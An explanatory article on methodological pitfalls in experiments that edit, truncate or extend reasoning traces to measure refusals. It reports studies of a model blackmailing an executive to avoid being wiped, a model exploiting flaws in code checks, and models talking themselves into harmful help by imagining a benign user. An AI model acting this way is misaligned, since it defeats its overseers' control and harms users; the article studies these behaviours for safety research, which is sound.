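# Validity Threats in Experiments That Edit, Cut or Extend a Model's Reasoning

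## Reasoning traces, refusals and why researchers intervene on them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach popular, mainly because longer working raised scores in mathematics and programming. Safety researchers study whether a longer trace makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests for help with something dangerous. Many of them insert sentences into the trace, cut it off early or prevent it from ending, and then count how often the model refuses. Several features of such experiments can produce a difference in refusals that is unrelated to the length of the reasoning, or hide a real effect of length.

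### How a model produces a trace and an answer

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model first generates a trace, which is a block of text set off by special markers, and after the closing marker it generates the answer in the same way. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that the decision to refuse or comply can form anywhere in this trace. In a chat model without a trace, the outcome depends on the first few tokens of the reply, which opens with something like "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can".

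One complete run on a prompt, including the trace and the answer, is a rollout. Two rollouts on the same prompt can differ because each token is a random draw, and an early difference carries forward because every later probability depends on the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should make all rollouts identical but often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman, sampled at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The completions differed because the load on the server varied. The number of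 requests the server processes together changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding errors, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is ranked first.

Small differences in wording can strongly affect whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a prompt asking for instruction in identity theft, one of a set they had picked because the outcome varied from trace to trace. When the trace began by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 refused consistently over fifteen rollouts. The model consistently complied when the trace instead began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" commit it.

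A single rollout therefore says little about a model. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that the proper object of study is the whole distribution of traces that a prompt can lead to. In symbols, with x for the prompt and r for a trace:

P(refusal | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(refusal | x, r)

The sum runs over every trace r the model might write, and each term multiplies the probability of that trace by the probability that the model refuses after it. There are too many possible traces to compute the sum directly, so experimenters sample rollouts and count the refusals. They can also intervene by fixing part or all of r by hand, in which case the model generates only what comes after.

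### Refusal rate and harmful-compliance rate

The refusal rate on a prompt is the share of rollouts in which the model declines the request. The harmful-compliance rate is the share in which it gives the harmful help requested. Papers often call the harmful-compliance rate an "attack success rate", even when the user made a plain request with no attack. Refusals are desirable only on harmful prompts, so careful studies also measure them on harmless ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) treats the two measurements as in tension, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts but be useless.

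An automated grader, usually a classifier or another language model, supplies the labels. In experiments by Ri and colleagues and by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the grader labels only the final answer, so a response with a trace full of dangerous detail still counts as a refusal if it ends in one. Some studies use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label. StrongREJECT, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used, scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help.

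Refusal and harm rates need not add up to 100 percent. Suppose that of 100 rollouts on a dangerous prompt, 40 are refusals and 25 contain harmful help. The other 35 might be vague, mistaken, or deliberately limited to safe generalities. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), which labels refusal and harm separately, warns that a response that isn't a refusal doesn't necessarily comply. Developers have also trained models to give responses that neither fully refuse nor fully comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI taught GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives high-level guidance without the operational detail. When asked for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, GPT-5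 withheld the numbers, named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Its answer began with "Sorry", and a grader could reasonably put it in more than one category.

Models with similar refusal rates can differ widely in how harmful their answers are. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nineteen reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests. EXAONE-32B gave no explicit refusal in 98 percent of its answers, and Qwen3-1.7B gave none in 95 percent. Yet the average risk of their answers, on a scale that runs to 100, was 63 for EXAONE-32B and 29 for Qwen3-1.7B. An experiment that reports only refusals can miss a change in harm of that size, so it matters which measure a claim about "safety" is based on.

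### Why longer reasoning might help or hurt

Longer reasoning may make a model safer because it gives the model time to apply rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some failures of earlier models to their having to respond instantly, without time to work through borderline requests. OpenAI trained its o-series models on the text of its safety rules and on traces that refer to them. In the published example, a user disguises a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its trace, the model decodes the request, finds a question about taking payments that the police cannot track, goes through the policy on assisting wrongdoing, and decides to refuse. A model that had to answer immediately would have had little chance to connect the decoded question with the rule.

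A model can also use its reasoning to justify complying with a harmful request. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models given further training on mathematics or code. Asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, such a model may write that the user is perhaps a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the prompt mentions no such person, and then help. In more than 85 percent of these cases, the model had also recognised in its trace that the request was harmful, so the failure did not come from overlooking the danger. A longer trace gives the model more opportunities to make such assumptions.

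Published findings are mixed on whether more reasoning makes models safer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, report that more reasoning made two OpenAI models harder to attack in many settings, with important exceptions. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that three Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers with thinking switched on than with it off. The length of the reasoning may also hardly matter. Ri and colleagues argue that the outcome is largely settled early in the trace and that later reasoning seldom changes it.

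### Confounding by the prompt

Comparing rollouts that have long traces with rollouts that have short ones, without intervening on the model, can't settle the question because the prompt influences both the length and the outcome. For example, OpenAI's o3, an earlier model than GPT-5, answered the request about the pyrotechnic charge in full when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly. Wording that leaves the purpose open makes compliance more likely. It also gives the model more to consider, which plausibly lengthens the trace.

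A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting illusion can be. Suppose an experimenter samples 100 rollouts on an openly malicious prompt and 100 on an ambiguous one. The model complies harmfully in 10 percent of rollouts on the malicious prompt and 60 percent on the ambiguous one, regardless of trace length. The only other difference is that the ambiguous prompt usually produces a long trace and the malicious one a short trace.

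| Prompt | Short traces | Harmful among them | Long traces | Harmful among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 90 | 9 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Ambiguous | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Both together | 100 | 15 (15%) | 100 | 55 (55%) |

Trace length has no effect in this example. Long traces look almost four times as dangerous as short ones in the bottom row only because the two columns contain different mixes of prompts, which statisticians call confounding.

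Some evidence suggests that real traces behave like this. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), a study of models that plan actions for robots, treats long deliberation as a possible sign of uncertainty. It found that trace length predicted which tasks had refusals that could change better than counts of ambiguous wording did. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), responses to harmless prompts were consistently longer than responses to harmful ones across two families of models. If the two kinds of prompt were pooled, long traces would tend to come from harmless requests and so look safe. The sign of a correlation between length and safety may therefore depend on the choice of prompts.

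Comparing rollouts within each prompt removes this particular problem, and in the table the difference falls to zero in both upper rows. Discarding prompts that lack either short or long traces is not enough. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) does this for mathematics and science questions, where harder problems draw longer traces. The filter reduces the confounding, but both prompts in the table would pass it, and the pooled gap would still be 40 points.

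Even comparing traces from the same prompt can mislead, because how a trace begins can affect its length. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) reports a possible example from thirty competition mathematics problems. When the researchers controlled the length of the trace by force, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy. When they let the model write freely and resampled until its traces fit under a length limit, looser limits went with lower accuracy on the same problems. They hypothesize that the short traces tended to be on the right track from the start, while the long ones contained mistakes and backtracking. Something similar could happen with refusals. A trace that starts out treating a request as legitimate may grow long because the model goes on to draft the requested help, in which case its length is a result of compliance rather than a cause.

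### Interventions on the trace

Experimenters intervene so that they, rather than the prompt or the way the trace begins, determine the trace's length or content. They do this in four main ways.

- They insert or replace text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), for instance, the researchers placed a hint in the thinking block and compared 100 rollouts per query with the hint against 100 without it.
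- In a forced stop, they end the trace at a token limit by adding the closing marker, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far.
- In a forced continuation, they block the closing marker when the model tries to end the trace, and usually add a word such as "Wait". Muennighoff and colleagues combined this with the forced stop under the name "budget forcing".
- In resampling, they keep the trace up to a chosen point and let the model generate the rest again, many times over. Macar and colleagues did this 100 times for each sentence they tested.

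Text that someone else places in the model's own turn, and from which the model must continue, is a prefill. It can stand in the trace or at the start of the visible answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used both, and where a commercial model did not allow prefills in its real thinking block they opened an imitation of one in the visible reply. An added "Wait" is a prefill one word long. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage at which a model processes its prompt, which is a different matter.)

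Prefills vary in how well they fit the text before them. Macar and colleagues call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the same preceding context, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system picks its next step, which here is the next token. Sentences written by a person or another model are usually off-policy. A sentence that the model itself wrote in one trace can also be off-policy in the middle of another. An advantage of resampling is that the model writes all of the text, in the order it normally would.

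Intervening removes the confounding but introduces new sources of error. A validity threat is a feature of an experiment that makes the measured difference depart from the effect of interest, which here is roughly how much the amount of reasoning changes an outcome rate. Four such threats recur in this research. The edited text may be off-policy, so that the result reflects how the model handles text it would be unlikely to write. The model may react to the edit itself, for example by rejecting the inserted passage and returning to its usual behaviour. Experimenters may sample so few rollouts that chance creates a difference or hides a real one. Graders may misjudge long outputs more often than short ones, so the measured rates can differ even when the model behaves the same in both conditions.

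## What "the effect of reasoning length" means

Changing the length of a reasoning trace also changes its content, whereas an experimenter can change a model's temperature and leave everything else as it was. A longer trace contains words that a shorter one lacks, and the content of those words may matter more than their number. For example, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that deleting failed attempts from traces substantially improved accuracy. The deletions also shortened the traces, but the paper attributes the improvement to the change in content, because the failed attempts had biased the reasoning that followed.

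Each way of changing length therefore has its own effect. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step reasoning on competition mathematics problems with two short conditions. In one, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 percentage points from reasoning against the requested answers and 16.0 against the forced ones. The gap arose because 79 percent of its requested answers ran past 16 tokens. All 80 of the long answers they sampled contained a reasoning step. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one measures what step-by-step reasoning adds to answers that often contain some reasoning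 already.

### Four ways to vary length

The simplest approach is to sample many rollouts on one prompt without intervening, then compare the long ones with the short ones. This shows whether a long trace predicts a bad outcome, which is useful for building a monitor. The relationship varies between models and between prompts. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) compared traces across problems and found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93 percent among traces of medium length to 44 percent in the longest tenth, while a Qwen3 reasoning model still reached 84 percent in the longest tenth. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured length relative to other traces on the same question and found that it mattered mainly on questions the model could solve some of the time. The counterpart in safety research would be prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

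Natural variation in length doesn't show what would have happened if a given trace had been longer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, came closer by pairing short and long traces in which a model followed the same plan on the same question. Before the pairing, longer traces from one small Qwen3 model were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. Within pairs, across thirteen independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace was correct only half a percentage point less often. But the pairing excludes cases in which extra length let the model replace a bad plan with a better one, which may be much of the benefit of longer reasoning.

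Forcing a model to stop shows what it would answer if it had to finish after a given number of tokens, while forcing it to continue shows what it does when it can't finish where it otherwise would have. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) chose to draw more samples rather than force longer outputs, because forcing may push a model outside its training distribution (the kinds of text it learned from).

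The remaining option is to change an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, or to train the model to reason for a different length. The model writes the whole trace, and the researcher learns what happens when a user or developer asks for more reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests that the model had to piece together from a long context. Raising the effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from low to medium to high increased the share of safe responses from 27.0 to 64.6 to 80.4 percent. The paper warns that effort may also affect self-correction, response style and whether the model applies its safety policy. Training can change even more. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added "Think for n tokens" to each training prompt, with n between 0 and 4,000, and rewarded a small model both for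 safety and for keeping to the length. Comparing the trained model with the original would mix the effects of length and safety training.

These methods can give opposite results. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), tighter token limits made three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 comply with fewer harmful requests, whereas less reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b less safe. The models and prompts also differ, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who read only one of them could form a confident, one-sided view of what longer reasoning does.

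### The target effect

A usable definition has to name the method. For a prompt x, two lengths a and b, and a method m of setting the length, the target effect is:

Effect of m on x, from a to b = P(outcome | x, m sets length to b) − P(outcome | x, m sets length to a)

The outcome can be a refusal or harmful compliance. Both probabilities are for the same prompt, which removes the confounding by prompt described earlier, and a researcher can average the differences over a set of prompts. When m is an effort setting, a and b are labels such as "low" and "high". In that case, the researcher should also report the realised length, the number of reasoning tokens the model produced, because models don't always follow instructions. When Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long answers a third of the time.

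Researchers often use one method to learn about another. A developer may want to know what a higher effort setting would do, while the experiment forces traces to continue by adding "Wait". The measured difference then contains more than the target effect:

Measured difference = target effect + change of content + reaction to the edit + unfinished runs + grading error + sampling noise

The table gives an invented example, in which the outcome is harmful compliance and the numbers are percentage points.

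| Term | Source | Size | Shrinks with more rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect | What the higher effort setting would do | +4 | No |
| Change of content | The added words lead the trace to matter it would not have contained at higher effort | +6 | No |
| Reaction to the edit | The model treats the added words as foreign and returns to its usual behaviour | −3 | No |
| Unfinished runs | More of the long runs hit the output limit before they reach an answer | −2 | No |
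| Grading error | The grader wrongly labels more of the long outputs as harmful | +3 | No |
| Sampling noise | Each rollout is a random draw | +2 | Yes |
| Measured difference | | +10 | |

Running a hundred times as many rollouts would cut the typical noise to a tenth. But the measured difference would settle near 8 points, still twice the target effect, and the narrow error bars would make it look trustworthy.

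The terms add up exactly if one starts from the ideal comparison and introduces the departures from it one at a time, but changing the order can move a point or two from one term to another. Whether a change of content counts as an error depends on the target. If the target is the effect of a developer raising the effort setting, new considerations that the model adds in the extra room are part of that effect, but considerations introduced by the experimenter's words are an error.

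### How an influence reaches the answer

The model computes every later token from text that includes the prompt, so the prompt can influence the answer directly. A model that recognises an openly malicious request may refuse it whatever the trace contains. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, looked for this direct path inside a very small model. They replaced the model's internal activity at the positions of the trace with activity from a run without a trace. For four of eight prompts, this swap had no measurably larger effect on the answer than a control swap elsewhere in the text. The result shows that the direct path can dominate, but eight prompts are too few to establish how often it does.

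The prompt can also affect the answer through the trace, by changing what the model writes there. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) isolates this path using traces that a model wrote in response to medical questions containing a misleading cue, but that never mentioned the cue. The researchers cut each trace at several points, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the cue, and sampled the answer 30 times. Since the cue was no longer in the prompt, any shift toward the misleading answer had to come through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava likewise found that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

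Reasoning length affects the answer through the trace, but an edit meant to change length can also affect the answer in other ways. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested partial traces by appending the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. The addition ends the reasoning, as intended, but it also implies that the model has just had an insight, which could make the answer bolder than a plain stop would. Inserting "Wait" raises a similar problem because it suggests that something in the reasoning so far is wrong.

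### Cutting and corrupting traces

Experiments of this kind predate reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. They worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks and changed its reasoning in four ways.

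- They cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. On three of the easier tasks, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time. On algebra word problems it did so more than 60 percent of the time.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there. The tasks came out in almost the same order.
- They had a model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning, to test whether the exact wording carried hidden information. Accuracy hardly changed.
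- They replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, in this case rows of dots, to test whether extra tokens help by themselves. Accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to know how the model actually reasoned. A summary of the work, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, reached the fairly hopeful conclusion that reasoning can be quite faithful for some combinations of task and model size. Others cited the paper as a reason to distrust written reasoning, and the blogger nostalgebraist objected to that reading in the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*.

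Nostalgebraist's main objection in the essay is that such experiments test only whether the answer depends on the trace alone, not whether the trace reflects the model's reasoning. On an easy question, the trace and the answer may both express information the model already had, in which case the trace is accurate even though cutting it doesn't change the answer. Nostalgebraist also compares the inserted mistakes to a machine that takes over a person's voice. The machine makes the person say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then gives back control just before the person names the main language of Paris. A person who then says "French" is being truthful, but would count as unfaithful in the experiment. Nostalgebraist adds that the corrupted text is outside the model's normal distribution, so the results may not apply to traces the model writes by itself.

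This criticism applies most to the inserted mistakes and less to the early cuts, where the model wrote every remaining sentence and only the stopping point is artificial. For research on length, it means that an unchanged answer after an edit has at least two explanations. The model may not have needed the trace, or it may have used the trace and rejected the edit. The original traces averaged only about four sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence about models that now write thousands of tokens.

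### What filler tokens can isolate

Filler comes closest to changing length alone. The same dots or numbers follow every question, so they contain no information about any particular one. If accuracy rises, that suggests extra tokens help even without reasoning in them. The negative result of 2023 did not hold for some later models, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had already cautioned that larger models might behave differently. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45 to 51 percent on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer without reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found gains in many of thirteen models. Counting from 1 to 100 before answering raised the same Claude model's accuracy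 on four-digit multiplication from 72 to 82 percent.

The position of the filler also matters. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helped when it came between the question and the answer but had no effect when it came before the question. This fits the idea that the model uses the extra tokens to work on a question it has already read.

Yet filler changes more than the amount of computation. Baherwani and colleagues note that it also shifts the positions of later tokens and the pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. In one experiment, filler still helped when they blocked it from drawing on the question, so computation about the question couldn't explain the benefit. The effect also depended on the filler. Lists of animals or fruits cut one large Qwen model's multiplication accuracy from about 91 percent to nearly zero, because the model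 abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. An experimenter who had tried only animal names might have concluded that added length severely harms accuracy.

As nostalgebraist points out, real reasoning also lets a model write down an intermediate result and build on it in the next step, which a row of dots doesn't. A null result with filler therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning is useless. Wang and Reid padded concise traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed within about five points of the unpadded traces in all six models they tested, while elaborated reasoning of similar length added between 2 and 25 points. All these experiments measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics, so they don't show whether filler would change a refusal rate.

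### Three hard cases

Suppose a trace grows by 500 tokens because it repeats the user's request. Greenblatt found that repeating a mathematics problem improved accuracy about as much as filler did, and more reliably in weaker models, even though repetition seems to add no content. Repeating a harmful request might make the danger clearer or push the model to comply. Under the definition above, the repetition's influence is part of the target effect if the model repeated the request because a developer raised the limit. If the experimenter inserted the repetition to simulate a higher limit, its influence counts as an effect of changed content.

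Now suppose the 500 tokens recall the developer's safety policy, and the model refuses more often. A developer who raised the effort setting can fairly credit the improvement to that setting, since the model used the extra tokens to recall the rules. But this doesn't show that any 500 tokens would have worked. An experimenter can test that by comparing the recalled policy with a sham edit that has the same form, position and length but leaves out the policy. Another test is to replace the 500 tokens with a one-sentence reminder of the policy. If the reminder works as well, length contributed little. Wang and Reid made a similar comparison in mathematics by examining what the longer trace in each pair had added. Checking of results was more common where the longer trace did better, while restating made no difference.

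The last case is a 1,000-token trace in which the model decides to refuse at token 300. Cutting the trace at token 350 changes nothing, but a cut at 250 may change a lot. The effect of length therefore depends on which two lengths are compared as well as how far apart they are, and "the last 650 tokens did not matter" is a much narrower finding than "length does not matter". The decision point is also hard to locate. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compares probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity, with a monitor that reads only the text. When the probes can predict the answer well before the monitor can, a cut just after the written decision falls well after the actual one.

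For some prompts the decision may come before the trace begins. Ri and colleagues compared models with thinking on and off, and found that 70 to 97 percent of prompts kept the same majority label, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, offer a score for how much an answer depends on its trace. They cut a trace of T tokens after each token k and record the probability of the final answer, p(k), which they compare with its probability after the whole trace, p(T):

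Score = (1/T) · Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. After training that rewarded only correct answers, a small Qwen model scored below 0.1 on 18 of 40 tasks. Yu and colleagues read scores close to zero as a sign that the model had decided before it started to think. But the score is an average, so it would also be close to zero if the first ten tokens of a 1,000-token trace had decided the answer.

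### Whether length is a cause at all

A sceptic could conclude that length is not a single cause. Repetition, policy recall and second thoughts all make a trace longer, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. Body weight raises the same problem in epidemiology, because people can lose weight through diet, exercise or illness, with very different consequences for their health. On this view, a claim such as "longer reasoning makes models less safe" has no definite meaning unless it specifies how the reasoning became longer.

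Reasoning length isn't a single cause, but many people who ask about its effect have a practical decision to make. A developer considering a higher token limit can run the same prompts under the old and new limits, keep everything else fixed, and compare the harmful-compliance rates. This comparison captures the combined effect of any repetition, recall and reconsideration that the new limit brings, which is what users will get. The result applies only to that model, that way of setting the limit and prompts like those tested, and it doesn't explain why the rate changed.

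Substituting a different intervention can lead to worse decisions. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use step-by-step reasoning for only a third of its models and wanted to choose those that gained most from it. The team would simply ask the other models for the final answer. If the team ranked its models by their gains over forced answers instead of requested ones, it lost a further 13 points of accuracy gain per chosen model on competition mathematics, where the best possible choice gained 56 points.

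## Edited text the model would not have written

When an experimenter inserts a sentence into a trace, it affects everything the model generates afterward. If the model would almost never have written that sentence there, the rest of the rollout starts from a context that rarely occurs in ordinary use. The refusal rate on a prompt is an average over possible traces, weighted by the probability of each, and a handwritten insertion can produce a trace with a probability close to zero. The experiment may accurately measure the refusal rate after that trace, even though the trace contributes almost nothing to the refusal rate users see.

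It is hard to predict how a model will react to text it would not have written. It may ignore the text, or treat it as a mistake and correct it. Either reaction makes the reasoning look less influential than it is. The model may also overreact, which makes the reasoning look more influential than it is. For example, it may drop a plan because of an inserted doubt, when a doubt it had produced itself would only have led it to check the plan. Using such text isn't always a flaw, because a developer who worries about attackers writing into the trace needs to know how the model handles text from outside.

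### Measuring how unlikely an edit is

A natural measure is the probability that the model itself assigns to the inserted text. For tokens z₁ to zₙ, inserted after a prompt x and a partial trace r, the log-probability is:

log P(z | x, r) = Σ log P(zₖ | x, r, z₁ … zₖ₋₁)

A text's total log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be above zero. A lower total means a less likely text, but the total falls with almost every added token, so it is a poor way to compare edits of different lengths. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, recorded log-probabilities in a study of cheating on programming tasks. The researchers started the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reasoning taken from other models, then counted how often it exploited a flaw in the automatic checks. Openings from a fine-tuned copy of the same model had an average total of −15.8 at five words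 and −145.9 at a hundred words. The average per word rose from about −3.2 to −1.5, so the longer openings were more natural despite their lower totals.

Averaging log-probabilities over a sentence can hide a single token that the model would almost never have written in that position. A twenty-token sentence in which each token had a probability of one half scores almost the same as a sentence with nineteen certain tokens and one that had a probability of one in a million.

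Log-probability also does not predict how strongly an edit will affect the model. In the same experiment, five-word openings written by Anthropic's Claude had an average log-probability of −28.8 and led to cheating in 0.5 percent of rollouts. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model averaged −44.5, making them millions of times less probable, but led to cheating in 3.8 percent. The researchers had cut the Qwen passages to begin where cheating first came up, which may explain their greater effect. Macar and colleagues tried to make handwritten edits more effective by giving an automated agent access to log-probabilities when it composed them. These edits were still less effective than sentences the model had generated itself.

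In principle, an experimenter can correct for an unlikely edit by weighting the result by the probability that the model would have written the edited text. EleutherAI did this to estimate how often the model would cheat without any inserted text. Early in training, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Most of the early cheating followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the model rarely came to cheat through reasoning like the inserted passages. An edit can therefore show that a line of reasoning leads to an outcome without showing that the outcome usually comes about that way.

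### Inserted and resampled sentences compared

Macar and colleagues compared off-policy edits with on-policy ones. In their main scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. In some rollouts, the model threatens to expose him. The researchers took 20 traces that had ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models. For each sentence, they resampled the rest of the trace 100 times, and a grader sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

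These rollouts give each sentence S a score for its importance:

Importance(S) = KL(outcomes when a sentence with a different meaning replaces S ‖ outcomes when S stays)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the size of a change but not its direction. The researchers then inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each trace to discourage blackmail. These sentences raised doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives, suggested a pause, or questioned the plan.

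The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the rest from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in different contexts. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate candidate sentences at the chosen position and kept those closest to the intended meaning. Off-policy insertions left the rate of blackmail almost unchanged. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely. Results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario and at randomly chosen positions.

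The researchers also classified whether the model, right after each inserted sentence, continued as before, acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

| Scenario and reaction | Sentence from another model | Handwritten | Same model, other context | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 26.1% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 9.7% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
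| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.2% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 25.7% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 3.8% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 70.5% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences and 11 percent of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues conclude that off-policy text triggers error correction. But the rates at which the model changed its plan differ by only three to five percentage points, far too little to explain the gap in final outcomes. The classification covered 128 characters on either side of the insertion, so it would miss cases where the model changed its plan and later changed back.

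A changed plan is not necessarily safer. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to drop the idea of using the executive's passcode and consider reporting his affair to his superiors instead. The resampled sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific. One of them, "However, that's speculative", dismissed the scheme the model had just described, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to almost anything.

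### Ideas that return after deletion

Deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. Suppose a trace contains a sentence recognising that a request is dangerous, and the model refuses in 90 percent of rollouts when the sentence stays. An experimenter deletes the sentence and resamples 100 times. In 80 rollouts the model expresses the same idea later, and it refuses in 72 of them. In the other 20 the idea never appears, and the model refuses in two. The overall refusal rate is 74 percent, so the deletion seems to lower it by only 16 points. In the 20 rollouts without the idea, the refusal rate is 10 percent, which is 80 points lower than with the original sentence.

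Macar and colleagues measure this persistence by resampling from the position of the sentence and finding the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and repeat this until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds the idea lasts is its resilience score. A stricter measure of importance uses only rollouts in which nothing similar appears anywhere later in the trace.

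All types of sentence in the blackmail traces had looked about equally influential under plain importance. Under the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more influential, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Those statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds.

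The stricter measure selects rollouts by what happens after the intervention, which can exaggerate an effect. In the example above, the model may have read the request as fiction in many of the 20 rollouts without the idea. That reading could have both kept the danger from coming up and made the model comply. If so, it explains part of the 80-point gap. The high scores for plans have a similar weakness, because a rollout in which no plan for blackmail ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason for the plan's absence. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, since this kind of selection would more likely have raised it.

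### When models follow inserted text

Other experiments found that foreign text can have a very large effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* asked three models for 50 ranked lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had an item that appeared in over 99 percent of ordinary answers, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers began the trace with a decision to leave that item out, followed by either a plausible reason or an absurd one, such as hatred of humans. Across 45,000 samples, including the ordinary answers, the share of lists with the item fell to between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model and the reason.

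DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44 percent of answers after a plausible reason for omitting it and in 26 percent after an absurd one. Models evidently don't ignore a passage just because it is strange. But the absurd versions also repeated the instruction ("NO Einstein"), which made them more forceful as well as less plausible. Both versions stated a decision outright, and the task had no correct answer to contradict it. The vague doubts in the blackmail experiment left the decision open and competed with a plan the model had already developed.

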